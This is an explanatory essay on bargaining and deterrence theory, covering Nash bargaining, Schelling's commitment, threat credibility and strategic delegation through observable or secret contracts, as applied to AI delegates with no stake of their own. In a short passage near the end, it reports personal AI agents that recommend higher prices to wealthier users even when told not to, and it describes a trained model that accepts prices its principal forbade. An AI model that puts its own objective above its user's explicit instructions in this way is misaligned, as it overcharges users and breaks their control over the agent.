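# Bargaining and deterrence when the negotiating agent has no stake of its own

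## What do bargaining and deterrence theory assume about who bears the losses?

Bargaining theory is the part of economics and game theory that studies how people divide a gain they can only make together, such as the profit on a sale. Deterrence theory developed alongside it in the study of war and diplomacy, and covers when the threat of punishment will stop someone from acting. Both explain behaviour by what each side stands to gain and lose. A buyer holds out for a lower price because the money is the buyer's own, and a government backs away from a border clash because its own soldiers and cities are at risk.

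Often, though, someone else negotiates, as when a lawyer settles a claim or an ambassador delivers an ultimatum. The person, firm or state that bears the gains and losses is the principal, and whoever negotiates or acts on its behalf is the delegate. Human delegates usually have a personal stake in the result, if only a fee or a career, but an AI delegate may have none. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write that groups of AI agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle. They expect such agents to become common as personal representatives. They add that making each agent faithful to its own principal does not prevent conflict, because the principals may want incompatible things. AI delegates will therefore bargain and make threats, so it matters how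 far the existing theory applies to them.

### Dividing a gain

Suppose an asset is worth nothing to its owner and 100 to a buyer. Any price between 0 and 100 leaves both better off than no sale, so self-interest alone does not determine the price. The disagreement point is what each side has if the talks fail. Here, both gain nothing, because the seller keeps a useless asset and the buyer keeps the money.

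The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule for picking one deal out of the range. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are what the two sides get from the deal and d₁ and d₂ are what they would have without one. At a price p the seller gains p and the buyer gains 100 − p, so the product is p(100 − p). A price of 40 gives 2,400, and so does a price of 60. A price of 50 gives 2,500, which is the maximum, and the asset sells at 50.

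In this formula, the price depends heavily on the disagreement point. If a second buyer has offered the seller 40, the product becomes (p − 40)(100 − p), which peaks at p = 70. That offer raises the price by 20, even if the seller argues no better than before.

Nash derived the product from three conditions on what a reasonable outcome looks like. First, there must be no other deal that both sides would prefer. Second, if the two sides' positions are interchangeable, they must gain equally. Third, removing deals that the parties would not have chosen must not change the one they do choose. Because the units of satisfaction are arbitrary, they can be rescaled so that the product-maximising deal gives each side a gain of exactly 1. No available deal then has gains adding up to more than 2. Imaginary deals can be added until the whole set is symmetrical, still with no total above 2. In this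 larger set, only the deal that gives 1 to each side meets the first two conditions. By the third condition, the parties still choose that deal when the imaginary ones are removed.

Nash openly assumed that bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes. He also assumed, less conspicuously, that the quantities in his formula are the bargainers' own satisfactions. In one of his examples, Bill and Jack swap belongings without using money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. The swap leaves Bill 12 ahead on his scale and Jack 5 ahead on his, and each scale measures only what the objects are worth to that person.

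If a negotiator values neither the asset nor the money, that negotiator's gain is zero at every price. The product of the two sides' gains is then also zero at every price, so the formula no longer selects one. It gives 50 again only if something makes the negotiator pursue the principal's gain.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Thomas Schelling (1956) doubted that logic alone could fix a price, even between owners. Each would rather give up a little more than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so somebody would retreat from any proposed price. Schelling therefore looked to tactics, above all commitment, which means removing or penalising one's own later options so that others expect a certain response. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000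 for the house. A price of $16,500 would now cost the buyer $21,500 in all, more than the house is worth to them. A seller who can see the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

Schelling listed several weaknesses in this device. The seller might find the third party and pay for the buyer's release from the bet, or might already have made a similar bet at $19,000, in which case there would be no sale. When the device does work, it is because the buyer himself would have to pay the $5,000.

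### A threat game

Nash's paper contains no threats, since it covers only situations in which neither side can affect the other's welfare without consent. Threats can be modeled with a different, simple game. A challenger can cross a line or stay back. If it crosses, a defender can punish it or do nothing. Crossing raises the challenger's payoff by 20 and lowers the defender's by 20. Punishment then lowers the challenger's payoff by 60 and the defender's by a further 30.

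| What happens | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger stays back | 0 | 0 |
| The challenger crosses and the defender lets it pass | +20 | −20 |
| The challenger crosses and the defender punishes | −40 | −50 |

Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, uses a game of this kind, in which a victim resists or complies and a threatener accepts or punishes. It treats blackmail and deterrence as the same art.

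Let p be the challenger's estimate of the chance of punishment. Crossing is then worth 20(1 − p) − 40p = 20 − 60p, and staying back is worth 0. The challenger crosses at p = 1/4, where crossing is worth 5, but stays back at p = 1/2, where it is worth −10. The two choices are worth the same at p = 1/3, so the threat deters only if the challenger puts the chance of punishment above one third. In general, the threshold is the gain from the forbidden act divided by the penalty, where the penalty is the full drop in payoff that punishment causes (here 60, from 20 to −40).

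Once the challenger has crossed, the defender gets −20 if it does nothing and −50 if it punishes, and punishing doesn't undo the crossing. A defender that counts its own losses will therefore do nothing. A challenger that can work this out sets p at zero and crosses. The defender's threat lacks credibility, meaning that the other side does not expect the defender to carry it out. If the threat had been believed, the defender would have lost nothing by making it. Slantchev (2014) makes the general point in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, that whoever makes a threat loses by it when it fails, while whoever makes a promise loses by it when it succeeds.

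Zagare (2023) objects that classical deterrence theory allows the same player to be rational at one point in a game and conditionally irrational at another. Here, that would mean a defender who calculates carefully when making the threat and then punishes at a loss. The alternative, perfect deterrence theory, adopts the game theorist Reinhard Selten's standard that a plan is rational only if the player would still want to follow it at every point where it calls for action. The bare threat in the table does not meet this standard, because the defender would lose by carrying it out.

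The game is one of deterrence, the use of a threat to stop someone from acting. Using a threat to make someone act is compellence, a term Schelling coined in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. If the challenger is already over the line and the defender wants it out, the challenger's payoffs don't change: leaving gives up 20, staying risks 60, and the threshold is still one third. But the defender now usually has to move first. To deter, it can lay a minefield and wait indefinitely, whereas to compel, it usually has to start something harmful and keep it going until the challenger gives way. It therefore needs a deadline and has to be able to withstand the harm to itself in the meantime. Both kinds of threat also need an assurance that complying will avert the punishment, because a challenger that expects to be punished whatever it does has no reason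 to comply.

Harm of this sort can re-enter Nash's formula. *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, because the two sides are in effect settling what the victim will pay to avoid a punishment that would hurt them both. Suppose someone can inflict a loss of 60 by taking a loss of 30, and demands a payment t for holding off. If the victim believes the threat, punishment is the disagreement point, and the Nash product is (60 − t)(30 + t), which is largest at t = 15. If the victim does not believe it, the payment is zero.

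### Whose loss does the work

The one-third threshold depends on the challenger treating the 60 as its own loss. Schelling used this condition to separate coercion from brute force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same 1966 book. Brute force works even on weeds and floods, but coercion needs a victim that can feel pain or has something to lose, and the coercer has to know what that victim treasures. A driver can hog the road by threatening a collision, but the threat "will not work against an unmanned vehicle".

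The person who decides and the person who suffers can also be different people, which changes how likely punishment must be to deter. A decision-maker who enjoys the whole gain of 20 but feels only half the penalty will hold back only if the chance of punishment is above two thirds. One who feels less than a third of the penalty will go ahead even if punishment is certain. In Schelling's example, the bombs that fell on London in 1940 were pure violence to the people under them, but to Churchill and the government they were a cause of inefficiency, making people late for work or afraid to go. The fear of a few casualties was not going to coerce Churchill's decisions.

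Having nothing to lose makes a party harder to threaten and also makes its own threats easier to believe. The defender's threat is hard to believe because the defender would bear the further loss of 30, and removing that loss removes the difficulty. Schelling remarked in a footnote to the 1956 essay that the first driver to become fully and visibly insured may win every contest over right of way, since that driver has no incentive left to avoid an accident and the others know it. In the same essay, he mentions handing a threat to an agent who is paid a salary to carry it out and is not responsible for any of the further losses. Later work on delegates with altered payoffs and on automated punishment takes this idea much further.

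A defender that does bear the 30 needs another way to be convincing. Ellsberg listed four techniques: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up forfeits, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing irrational (or, as with Hitler, being so). The house bet is an example of a forfeit. If the defender must pay some amount F whenever it lets a crossing pass, it compares −50 with −20 − F, and any forfeit above 30 makes punishment the better choice. Reputation can have the same effect. Suppose an unpunished crossing would invite two more, the defender would lose 20 from each, and punishing the first would prevent them. The defender would then lose 60 in total by letting the first one pass, but only 50 by punishing it.

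The game theorist Roger Myerson (2009) gives an example in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* in which two players meet twice. In the first meeting, a player can gain 20 by turning on a friendly partner. In the second, each player gets 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are hostile, and either pattern is stable once the players expect it. If turning on a partner in the first meeting leads to hostility in the second, the player who does it gains 20 but loses 30, so neither player does. The threat to turn hostile is credible because a player who expects hostility does best by being hostile too.

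Forfeits and reputations, then, work only on someone who would mind losing them. Irrevocable binding doesn't depend on this, because it removes the tempting option. An army that has burnt the bridge behind it will fight whether or not its commander cares about keeping promises.

Having nothing to lose most obviously harms one's own side when it needs to make a promise. Schelling pointed out that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued. A firm without that right would have trouble borrowing money, because lenders, like customers, deal with a firm because they could make it pay. A contractor that has no assets to cover damages, or whose reputation nobody follows, may be unable to make a deal that both sides want.

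### Four meanings of "stake"

To say that a negotiator "has a stake" can mean several things, and the theory above uses them more or less interchangeably.

A stake can mean pay that depends on the result, like an estate agent's commission. Such pay may not match the principal's interests well. Schelling noted that some bargaining agents earn more for reaching an agreement than for getting good terms.

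It can mean harm from a penalty, as with the driver who values life and limb, or the prisoner who dreads jail.

A stake can mean concern for one's reputation or survival. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has many later accidents to settle and needs to be known for carrying out its threats. Myerson gives a similar explanation for the good conduct of high officials, who would lose their privileged position if they abandoned their legal role.

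Having a stake can also mean being instructed to care about losses that fall on someone else. In Schelling's house example, one buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. This agent has made no bet and loses nothing if the sale falls through. But if the seller knows about the instructions, the seller is in the same position as when facing the buyer who stands to lose a $5,000 bet.

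The word "stake" is most useful for gains and losses that fall on the delegate itself, including its pay, harm to it, and its reputation or survival. The delegate's objective is what its choices in fact pursue, whether that comes from pay, instructions or training. A concern that the delegate is instructed to have is part of its objective. An AI delegate can have an objective even if it earns no wages, suffers nothing from a penalty, and has no career or continued existence that it acts to protect.

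If such a delegate is told to maximise the seller's gain, Nash's formula applies again and gives 50. If a delegate in the challenger's place is told to count the principal's 60 in full, and follows that instruction, it will compute 20 − 60p and stop at the same one-third threshold as a challenger that bears the penalty. If it is told only to gain ground, it will count the 20, ignore the 60 and cross every time. None of these delegates has a stake, but they behave differently because their objectives differ, so an opponent cannot tell whether a threat will work just from knowing that the delegate has nothing to lose.

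Economists have had a reason to treat a negotiator's stake and objective as the same thing. Myerson explains that they prefer to take selfish, material preferences as given, because a theorist who could reshape preferences at will could "solve" poverty by teaching the poor to love it. This assumption is sensible for human negotiators, and it lets each side guess the other's aims from what the other stands to lose. But an AI delegate's preferences are shaped by people, through training and instructions that the opponent may not know. A challenger estimating p then has to estimate the delegate's objective, which can no longer be inferred from the defender's visible losses.

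## How can a delegate's different payoffs win a better deal?

An owner who gets nothing from keeping an asset has trouble refusing a low price for it, since any price beats no sale. The owner can instead send a delegate who would lose money by accepting that price and so would readily refuse it. Strategic delegation means choosing a delegate whose objective differs from one's own in order to change how others behave. The basic theory assumes that the other side can see and verify the delegate's pay terms or instructions (an observable contract), and that nobody can change the contract once the other side has responded to it. Both assumptions often fail in practice, but they make the mechanism easier to follow.

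Schelling's 1956 essay describes two ways a bargaining agent can make a position firm. One is to carry instructions that are visibly hard to change, like those of the house buyer with the absent board. Similarly, if the US executive negotiates tariffs under a law that Congress will not reconvene in time to amend, its partners can see that it has no power to concede. If the executive is free to strike the best deal it can, its partners may wait for it to give way. The other way is to bring in an agent with incentives of its own, like the insurer with its reputation to protect.

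In a footnote, Schelling also described how a bargainer could change its own incentives by selling part of the proceeds in advance. In the earlier example, an asset is worth 0 to its owner and 100 to the buyer. Suppose the owner sells an outsider, for 95, the right to receive 99 from any sale. The owner would now lose money by selling below 99, so the buyer must pay at least 99 or go without. If the sale goes through at 99, the owner keeps the 95 and the outsider makes 4. Like the house bet, the scheme fails if the other side can make a deal with the outsider. Schelling imagined firms that specialise in buying such rights and protect a reputation for never renegotiating.

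### Four delegates and one sale

Suppose the owner hires a delegate who keeps 10 per cent of the price. The delegate gains 0.1p from a sale at price p and nothing if the talks fail, so the Nash product is 0.1p(100 − p). The factor of 0.1 scales the product equally at every price, so the product is still highest at a price of 50. Cai and Cont (2001) prove in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* that this holds for any commission proportional to the price. An up-front fee makes no difference either, because the delegate keeps it whether or not there is a sale. A higher commission may make the delegate work harder, but it does not by itself strengthen the delegate's bargaining position.

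Suppose the delegate instead earns 10 per cent of the part of the price above 60, and owes the owner 10 per cent of any shortfall. The delegate would then lose 0.5 on a sale at 55 but nothing by walking away. The Nash product becomes 0.1(p − 60)(100 − p), which peaks at 80. The owner pays a commission of 2 and keeps 78, compared with 45 under the plain commission. The contract leads to the same price as a rival offer of 60 would, even without a rival buyer.

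The buyer can use the same tactic. Suppose the buyer's delegate earns a share of the amount by which the price falls below 40, and owes the same share of any excess. Against an owner who negotiates in person, this delegate would get the asset for 20. Against the seller's delegate with the minimum of 60, no deal is possible, because every price leaves at least one delegate worse off than walking away. A gain of 100 is lost, even though both principals would have preferred a price of 50 to no deal.

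This happens only if the principals write their contracts without seeing each other's. A buyer who already knew about the minimum of 60 would give the delegate a ceiling of, say, 62 and pay 61. Schelling described the same danger for bargainers who mail binding offers. Each may have signed before the other's letter arrives, and then neither can concede. But absolute commitments are a special case. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) models bargainers who can back down at a penalty. Bargainers who are familiar with each other then agree immediately, although delay can occur in other equilibria of the model.

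The last delegate earns the same fixed wage whether the asset sells for 1, sells for 99 or does not sell at all. The Nash product is therefore zero for every outcome, as it is for any negotiator who gains nothing from a deal, so the theory makes no prediction.

A delegate on a fixed wage has no reason to give in to the buyer but also no reason to hold out, so having nothing to lose doesn't by itself make a negotiator tough. The delegate's behaviour is indeterminate until someone supplies an objective. Humans on a fixed wage usually supply their own, such as pleasing the boss or getting home on time. For an AI delegate, the instruction "close the sale quickly" is as easy to write as "get the highest price". Likewise, Schelling's salaried agent will carry out a threat only because of an order or because the salary depends on it.

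### Choosing the minimum price

If a minimum of 60 is good for the seller, a higher one should be better. A seller who knows that the buyer values the asset at 100 can use a target contract, which pays the delegate a fixed sum for reaching a stated price and nothing (or a penalty) for anything less. With a target of 99, the delegate gains the same amount from any price of 99 or more. Raising the price above 99 therefore only shrinks the buyer's gain, which lowers the Nash product, so the asset sells at 99.

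Sellers rarely know the buyer's limit so precisely. Suppose the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and only the delegate will learn it, on meeting the buyer. A target of 99 now sells the asset about one time in a hundred and brings in about 1 on average. With no minimum, the delegate and the buyer always agree on half the buyer's valuation, and the average is 25. With a minimum of z, a buyer whose valuation is s pays the price halfway between z and s, or leaves if s is below z. Averaged over all buyers, the seller's revenue before commission is

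(10,000 + 200z − 3z²) / 400

Revenue is largest when z is 33⅓, and it is also 33⅓ at that point. This is a third more than the seller gets with no minimum, but a third of the buyers leave without buying, even though nearly all of them would have paid something.

The seller can't avoid this by telling the delegate to charge whatever the buyer can afford, because in Cai and Cont's model the seller sees only the money that comes back, and a low price could mean either a poor buyer or a lazy delegate. In their numerical example, valuations range from 10 to 950 and the best minimum lies between 365 and 390. About 39 per cent of negotiations then fail, which destroys roughly 16 per cent of the gains from trade. Even so, the seller's expected payoff is more than 65 per cent higher than without the minimum, while the buyer's falls from 256 to 115.

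Car dealerships may use a contract of this kind. Salespeople typically earn 25 to 30 per cent of the gross profit on a car, calculated from the invoice price. But manufacturers pay the dealer back 2 or 3 per cent of the invoice after the sale, and often add other rebates, so the dealer's real cost is below the invoice price. A salesperson therefore refuses to go below the invoice price even when the dealership would still make money. Cai and Cont suggest that dealerships base the commission on the invoice price for this reason.

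In the example with valuations between 0 and 100, the best take-it-or-leave-it price is 50, which brings in 25 on average because half the buyers refuse it. A delegate with a minimum of 33⅓ brings in more by charging rich buyers more and still selling to some of the poorer ones. So the seller benefits from setting a minimum and leaving the delegate free above it.

### Two firms choosing how much to produce

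The best-known results on strategic delegation are about managers of competing firms. Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (1987, *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*) and Sklivas (1987) asked whether an owner who cares only about profit should hire a manager with the same goal.

Suppose two firms make the same product, and the market price falls by 1 for every extra unit that either of them sells. If the first unit could sell for 30 more than it costs to make, then firm 1's profit is

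q₁(30 − q₁ − q₂)

where q₁ and q₂ are the two firms' outputs. For any given q₂, firm 1 does best by producing (30 − q₂)/2, and the same holds for firm 2 with the labels swapped. Both conditions hold when each firm produces 10. The profit on each unit is then 10, so each firm makes 100.

Now the owner of firm 1 hires a manager and pays a share of the firm's profit plus a bonus for volume, so that the manager treats every unit sold as worth an extra b. The manager chooses q₁ to maximise

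q₁(30 + b − q₁ − q₂)

and therefore produces (30 + b − q₂)/2, which is more than the owner would. The owner of firm 2 can see the contract, expects the extra output to push the price down, and cuts back. Solving the two conditions together gives q₁ = 10 + 2b/3 and q₂ = 10 − b/3. The profit on each unit is 10 − b/3, so firm 1 earns

(10 + 2b/3)(10 − b/3)

Firm 1's profit is largest at b = 7.5. Firm 1 then produces 15 units and firm 2 produces 7.5, with a profit of 7.5 on each unit, so firm 1 makes 112.5 and firm 2 makes 56.25. The owner can reduce the manager's salary by the expected bonus, so the manager's pay need not change the comparison.

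Firm 1 has become a Stackelberg leader, a firm that can fix its output first and leave its rival to adapt. But with firm 2 producing only 7.5, firm 1's owner would make more by producing 11.25 than 15. If firm 2 expected the owner to switch to 11.25, it would not have cut its output so far, so the result depends on a contract that stays fixed.

Firm 2's owner can also hire a manager. If firm 2's bonus is b₂, the best bonus for firm 1 is (30 − b₂)/4, and the two bonuses are best replies to each other when both are 6. Each firm then produces 12 units and earns 6 on each, for a profit of 72.

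| Who hires a manager with a volume bonus | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| Only firm 1 | 112.5 | 56.25 |
| Only firm 2 | 56.25 | 112.5 |
| Both | 72 | 72 |

Each owner earns more by hiring such a manager, whatever the other owner does (112.5 instead of 100 if the other doesn't hire one, and 72 instead of 56.25 if the other does). Both therefore hire one, and each earns 28 less than if neither had, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Customers benefit, since total output rises from 20 to 24 and the price falls by 4.

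In *Managerial delegation theory revisited*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini report that the dilemma also arises when owners reward managers for market share or for beating the rival's profit. But they show that the usual results can fail to hold if managers bargain over their own pay. Some owners may then do better by not delegating.

An aggressive manager is the wrong choice when firms set prices instead of quantities and their products differ somewhat, because a price cut by one firm provokes a cut by the other. Owners then prefer managers who are known to be reluctant to cut prices, since this lets the rival keep its own prices up. Fershtman and Judd find that these owners reward managers with less than the full marginal profit on extra sales, whereas owners in the quantity game reward them with more. Sklivas finds that delegation moves quantity competition closer to perfect competition and price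 competition closer to collusion.

Haggling strengthens the second effect. In *Delegated bargaining and competition*, Gabrielsen and Roth (2004) study producers that sell through independent dealers, who set a list price and then bargain with each customer. A high wholesale price raises the lowest price the dealer will accept and encourages the rival's dealer to charge more. If customers learn the wholesale price only after travelling to the dealer, they can end up worse off than if nobody could haggle.

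The best objective for a delegate therefore depends on how the other side will respond to it. An aggressive manager leads the rival to produce less in the quantity game, but would start a price war in the price game. Similarly, telling a delegate to "be tough" can help the principal in one negotiation and hurt them in another.

### Cooperation through observable contracts

The two owners in the quantity game end up with 72 each partly because they can only offer volume bonuses. Their race started because the contracts were visible, but with a wider choice of contracts, that visibility can end it. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, show that when everyone knows the contracts, any Pareto-optimal outcome can become the unique equilibrium of the delegation game. An outcome is Pareto-optimal for the owners if no other outcome would make one of them better off without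 making the other worse off.

Target contracts can win both firms a better deal. Together, the two firms can earn at most 225, by producing 15 units in total. If they split this equally, each produces 7.5 units and earns 112.5. Owners who choose outputs themselves cannot sustain this arrangement, because either could raise output to 11.25 and earn about 126.6 while the other still produced 7.5. But if each owner promises the manager a fixed bonus for a profit of at least 112.5, and nothing extra for a higher profit, a manager who already earns the bonus at 7.5 gains nothing by producing 11.25.

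The contract also protects each owner against the other. Since the two firms can earn at most 225 together, firm 1 can earn more than 112.5 only if firm 2 earns less than that. Firm 2's manager would then miss the bonus and have no reason to hold back output. In this simple version, the managers could still get stuck at outputs so high that neither can reach the target by changing only their own firm's output, so the contract works only if they settle on the outcome that pays them both.

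Targets can work in the same way for the sale of the asset. If the seller's delegate earns a bonus only at 70 or above, and the buyer's delegate only at 70 or below, then 70 is the only price at which both earn it. The contracts have fixed a price that neither principal would have reached by haggling in person. But the deal now depends on some price meeting both targets, as the example of the delegates with limits of 60 and 40 showed.

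Cai and Cont list the conditions for the cooperative result: every principal can hire a delegate, the contracts are observable and cannot be renegotiated, and there are no agency problems. An agency problem arises when a delegate can serve its own interests at the principal's expense, for example by shirking unseen. Human delegates nearly always bring some of these problems.

### Writing the objective instead of paying for it

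An AI delegate can pursue an objective without being paid, which removes some of the difficulties that owners have with human delegates. In Cai and Cont's model, a seller who raises the minimum price also weakens the delegate's reason to work at bargaining, because fewer sales will earn a commission. An AI delegate doesn't need a commission to keep working, so the seller can set the minimum price for strategic reasons alone. It also doesn't bargain over its own salary, and its principal can give it an objective that few people would accept as a job, such as losing a thousand sales in a row before accepting 59.

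*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analyses what happens when users choose their learning software's objective in this way. Each of two firms tells its software what a unit costs to produce, and the programs then play the quantity game repeatedly. The programs minimise regret, so over time each does about as well as it would have done by always choosing the single output that was best in hindsight. Neither chooses its output to punish or influence the other.

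The true cost of a unit in the example is 1/2. If both firms report it honestly, each makes 1/36. If only firm 1 lies, its best report is 3/8, which makes its software overproduce and raises its profit to 1/32. When both firms choose their reports strategically, both report 2/5 and each makes only 1/50. Multiplied by 3,600, these profits are 100, 112.5 and 72, the same as with the managers' bonuses. Telling the software that a unit costs less has the same effect on its choices as paying a manager extra to sell it, but the firm pays no bonus.

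The rival's software in this model also has no access to the false cost. It faces a higher output round after round and learns to produce less. A machine's objective can therefore influence an opponent through the machine's behaviour, even without a published contract, if the two sides meet often enough for the opponent to learn. This helps little in a single negotiation over a house. Misreporting can also benefit both users, as in another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, where both do better when both misreport than when both are honest.

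A principal may also misstate its aims to correct for its own delegate. The software in the quantity game serves its user faithfully, and lying helps the user because the other side responds. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) holds the other side's delegates fixed and shows that the principal's gain from lying then equals the difference between the result the delegate gets from an honest report and the best result it could be steered to get. Suppose a buyer's best bid is half of what the item is worth, but a safety rule caps bids at 40 per cent of the reported value. A buyer who values the item at 100 should report 125, because the capped bid is then 50. Dube imposed a similar cap on language models from five providers, and for all five, honest reports lost some of the available gain and inflated reports recovered it. Someone who sees an exaggerated objective therefore can't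 tell whether it is meant to pressure an opponent or to correct for the principal's own delegate.

Paying a human and instructing a machine also differ in how closely the delegate follows the contract. A commission above 60 works because the delegate wants the money, and anyone who knows the terms can work out what the delegate will refuse. An instruction works only if the machine's choices follow it. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) uses the term "adversarial delegation" for personal AI agents that recommend higher prices to wealthier users, even when the user has explicitly asked them not to. The instruction is clear, but the agent pursues a different objective. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, draw a related distinction for human delegates between "incentive" and "instructive" delegation, and find that the benefits of hidden delegation depend on which type is used.

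Someone other than the principal may also shape a machine's objective. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) notes that theories of delegation assume an organisation sets the limits on its own decisions and can revise them through incentives, monitoring and internal controls. A firm that negotiates through a model trained by another company controls only some of those limits. Dube likewise notes that a delegate run by a trading platform may answer to the platform. If a firm tells its delegate to refuse anything below 60, but the model's training makes it accept 55, a buyer who has dealt with the same model before will offer 55.

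## What if the delegate's instructions are secret or can be changed?

Firm 1's volume bonus worked because firm 2's owner could read the manager's contract and knew it would stay in force. But most contracts are private, and the people who signed them can usually change them. The prompt that instructs an AI delegate is even easier to change, because its principal can rewrite it in seconds without telling anyone.

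### Secret contracts

Suppose firm 2's owner can't see the manager's contract. Firm 2 then sets its output by the terms it expects, not the real ones. If it expects the bonus of 7.5, it produces 7.5 units. But against 7.5 units, firm 1 earns more by producing 11.25 units than 15, so its owner does best by leaving the bonus out. Firm 2's owner can work this out, and so stops expecting a bonus. The only equilibrium is for both firms to produce 10 units, as they did before anyone hired a manager.

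Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, proved that, under certain conditions, a game between delegates with secret contracts has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as the game between their principals. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own plan.

Secrecy can help the principals. Secret contracts return each owner to 100, up from the 72 each earned when both could publish volume bonuses. But secrecy rules out the target contracts that earned each firm 112.5, because either owner could privately replace the target with a plain share of the profit.

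Katz added that the conditions for the result typically fail. Principals also write contracts to motivate delegates and to share risk with them, and a term that serves either purpose can commit the delegate as a side effect. An opponent who knows how an industry normally pays its agents can guess such terms without seeing them. This argument applies less to an AI delegate, which needs neither a commission to motivate it nor protection from risk.

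### Threats that nobody tests

In the quantity game, both firms choose at the same time. Secret contracts can have more effect when one side moves first. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, give an example in which a proposer makes either a low or a high offer and a responder accepts or rejects it. An accepted low offer gives the proposer 5 and the responder 1, and an accepted high offer reverses these payoffs. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who acts in person will accept 1 rather than get nothing, so the proposer makes a low offer.

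Suppose the responder can hire a delegate for a small fee. A tough contract pays the delegate for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, while a weak contract pays for accepting either. A low offer earns the proposer 5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, and a high offer earns 1 either way. If the proposer can see that the contract is tough, it therefore makes the high offer. If it can't see the contract, it makes the high offer when it puts the chance of a tough contract above four fifths.

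The responder has no reason to undermine this belief by secretly switching to a weak contract, because both kinds of delegate accept the high offer. A tough contract would hurt the responder only after a low offer, which the proposer never makes. Firm 1's owner, by contrast, could gain from dropping the bonus because the manager's extra output was costing the firm money every day.

This is consistent with Katz's result, because the high offer was already a Nash equilibrium outcome without delegates. That equilibrium depended on the responder's threat to reject a low offer. Nobody would believe the threat from a responder acting in person, but it becomes believable when a delegate is paid to carry it out.

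However, the low offer is also still an equilibrium. If the proposer expects any delegate to be weak, the responder does better to hire nobody. Koçkesen and Ok argue that this expectation is unreasonable as long as the proposer can see whether it is facing a delegate. A responder acting in person is sure of getting 1. Paying a weak delegate to accept the same low offer would leave less than 1, so no responder would hire one. A proposer who meets a delegate should therefore conclude that the contract is tough. If proposers reason this way, the responder always hires a delegate, provided the total cost is below 4.

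A similar result holds for a large class of games in which the players move in turn, provided that only one side can delegate, hiring is visible and costs something, and nobody changes the contract later. The cost makes hiring informative, which is a problem for applying the result to AI delegates. They cost very little and save time, so a responder might send a weak one purely for convenience. Meeting an AI delegate therefore reveals little about its instructions.

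In an experiment, proposers drew the opposite inference. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that responders who used a delegate under a hidden contract got a smaller share, because proposers thought the delegate was more willing to accept a tough offer. Koçkesen and Ok point out that the contracts in this experiment differed from those in their model.

Fershtman and Kalai find that the benefit of hidden delegation also depends on whether the game is repeated and on how likely the other side is to see the contract, though a fairly small chance can be enough. Suppose the proposer sees the contract with probability x and makes a low offer whenever it doesn't. Before fees, a tough contract brings the responder 5x on average and a weak one brings 1, so the tough contract is better if x is above one fifth. If the proposer instead makes a high offer whenever it doesn't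 see the contract, the tough contract is better at any x above zero. A proposer who knows that x is above one fifth can therefore expect a tough contract even without seeing it.

### Unreliable evidence

A rival may have good but imperfect evidence of a delegate's instructions. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a little noise in how the other side observes a commitment can entirely remove the advantage of committing first.

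Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, designed a laboratory game like Bagwell's. A leader either expands or doesn't, and a follower then either gives way or stands firm. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's listed first.

| | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader does not expand | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

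The follower does best to give way if the leader has expanded and to stand firm otherwise. When the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader expands and gets 4.80, instead of the 3.20 from not expanding.

Suppose instead that the follower gets a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader expands, it will treat any report that the leader has not expanded as an error and give way. But then the leader does better by not expanding, which brings it 6.40, so the follower cannot be certain that the leader expands. If neither side randomizes, the only equilibrium is for the leader not to expand and the follower to stand firm. The leader gets 3.20, the same as if the follower had seen nothing of its choice.

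van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that this depends on ruling out plans with a random element. There is another equilibrium in which the leader expands 99 per cent of the time. A report that it has not expanded is then equally likely to be true or false, because a failure to expand is exactly as rare as an error. The follower gives way after about half of such reports. This is just enough to stop the leader from gaining by expanding less often, and the leader earns about 4.78 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation.

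Huck and Müller's students behaved more like this second equilibrium. With 1 per cent errors, 13 of the 20 leaders expanded in the first round and 19 did so in the fifth. With 10 per cent errors, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a longer session at the same error rate, 9 of the 11 leaders expanded in each of the last three rounds. Most followers trusted the reports. When a report said that the leader had expanded, followers stood firm in only 16 of 212 cases.

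Imperfect evidence of a commitment seems to influence people, at least once they have some experience of the game. But the leaders in this experiment could not tamper with the report. Each leader drew a numbered chip from an urn to decide whether the report would be accurate, and the experimenters then wrote it. A principal who shows a rival a copy of a prompt can choose which prompt to show. The experiment therefore supports relying on evidence that is sometimes wrong by accident, but not on evidence that the other side can forge.

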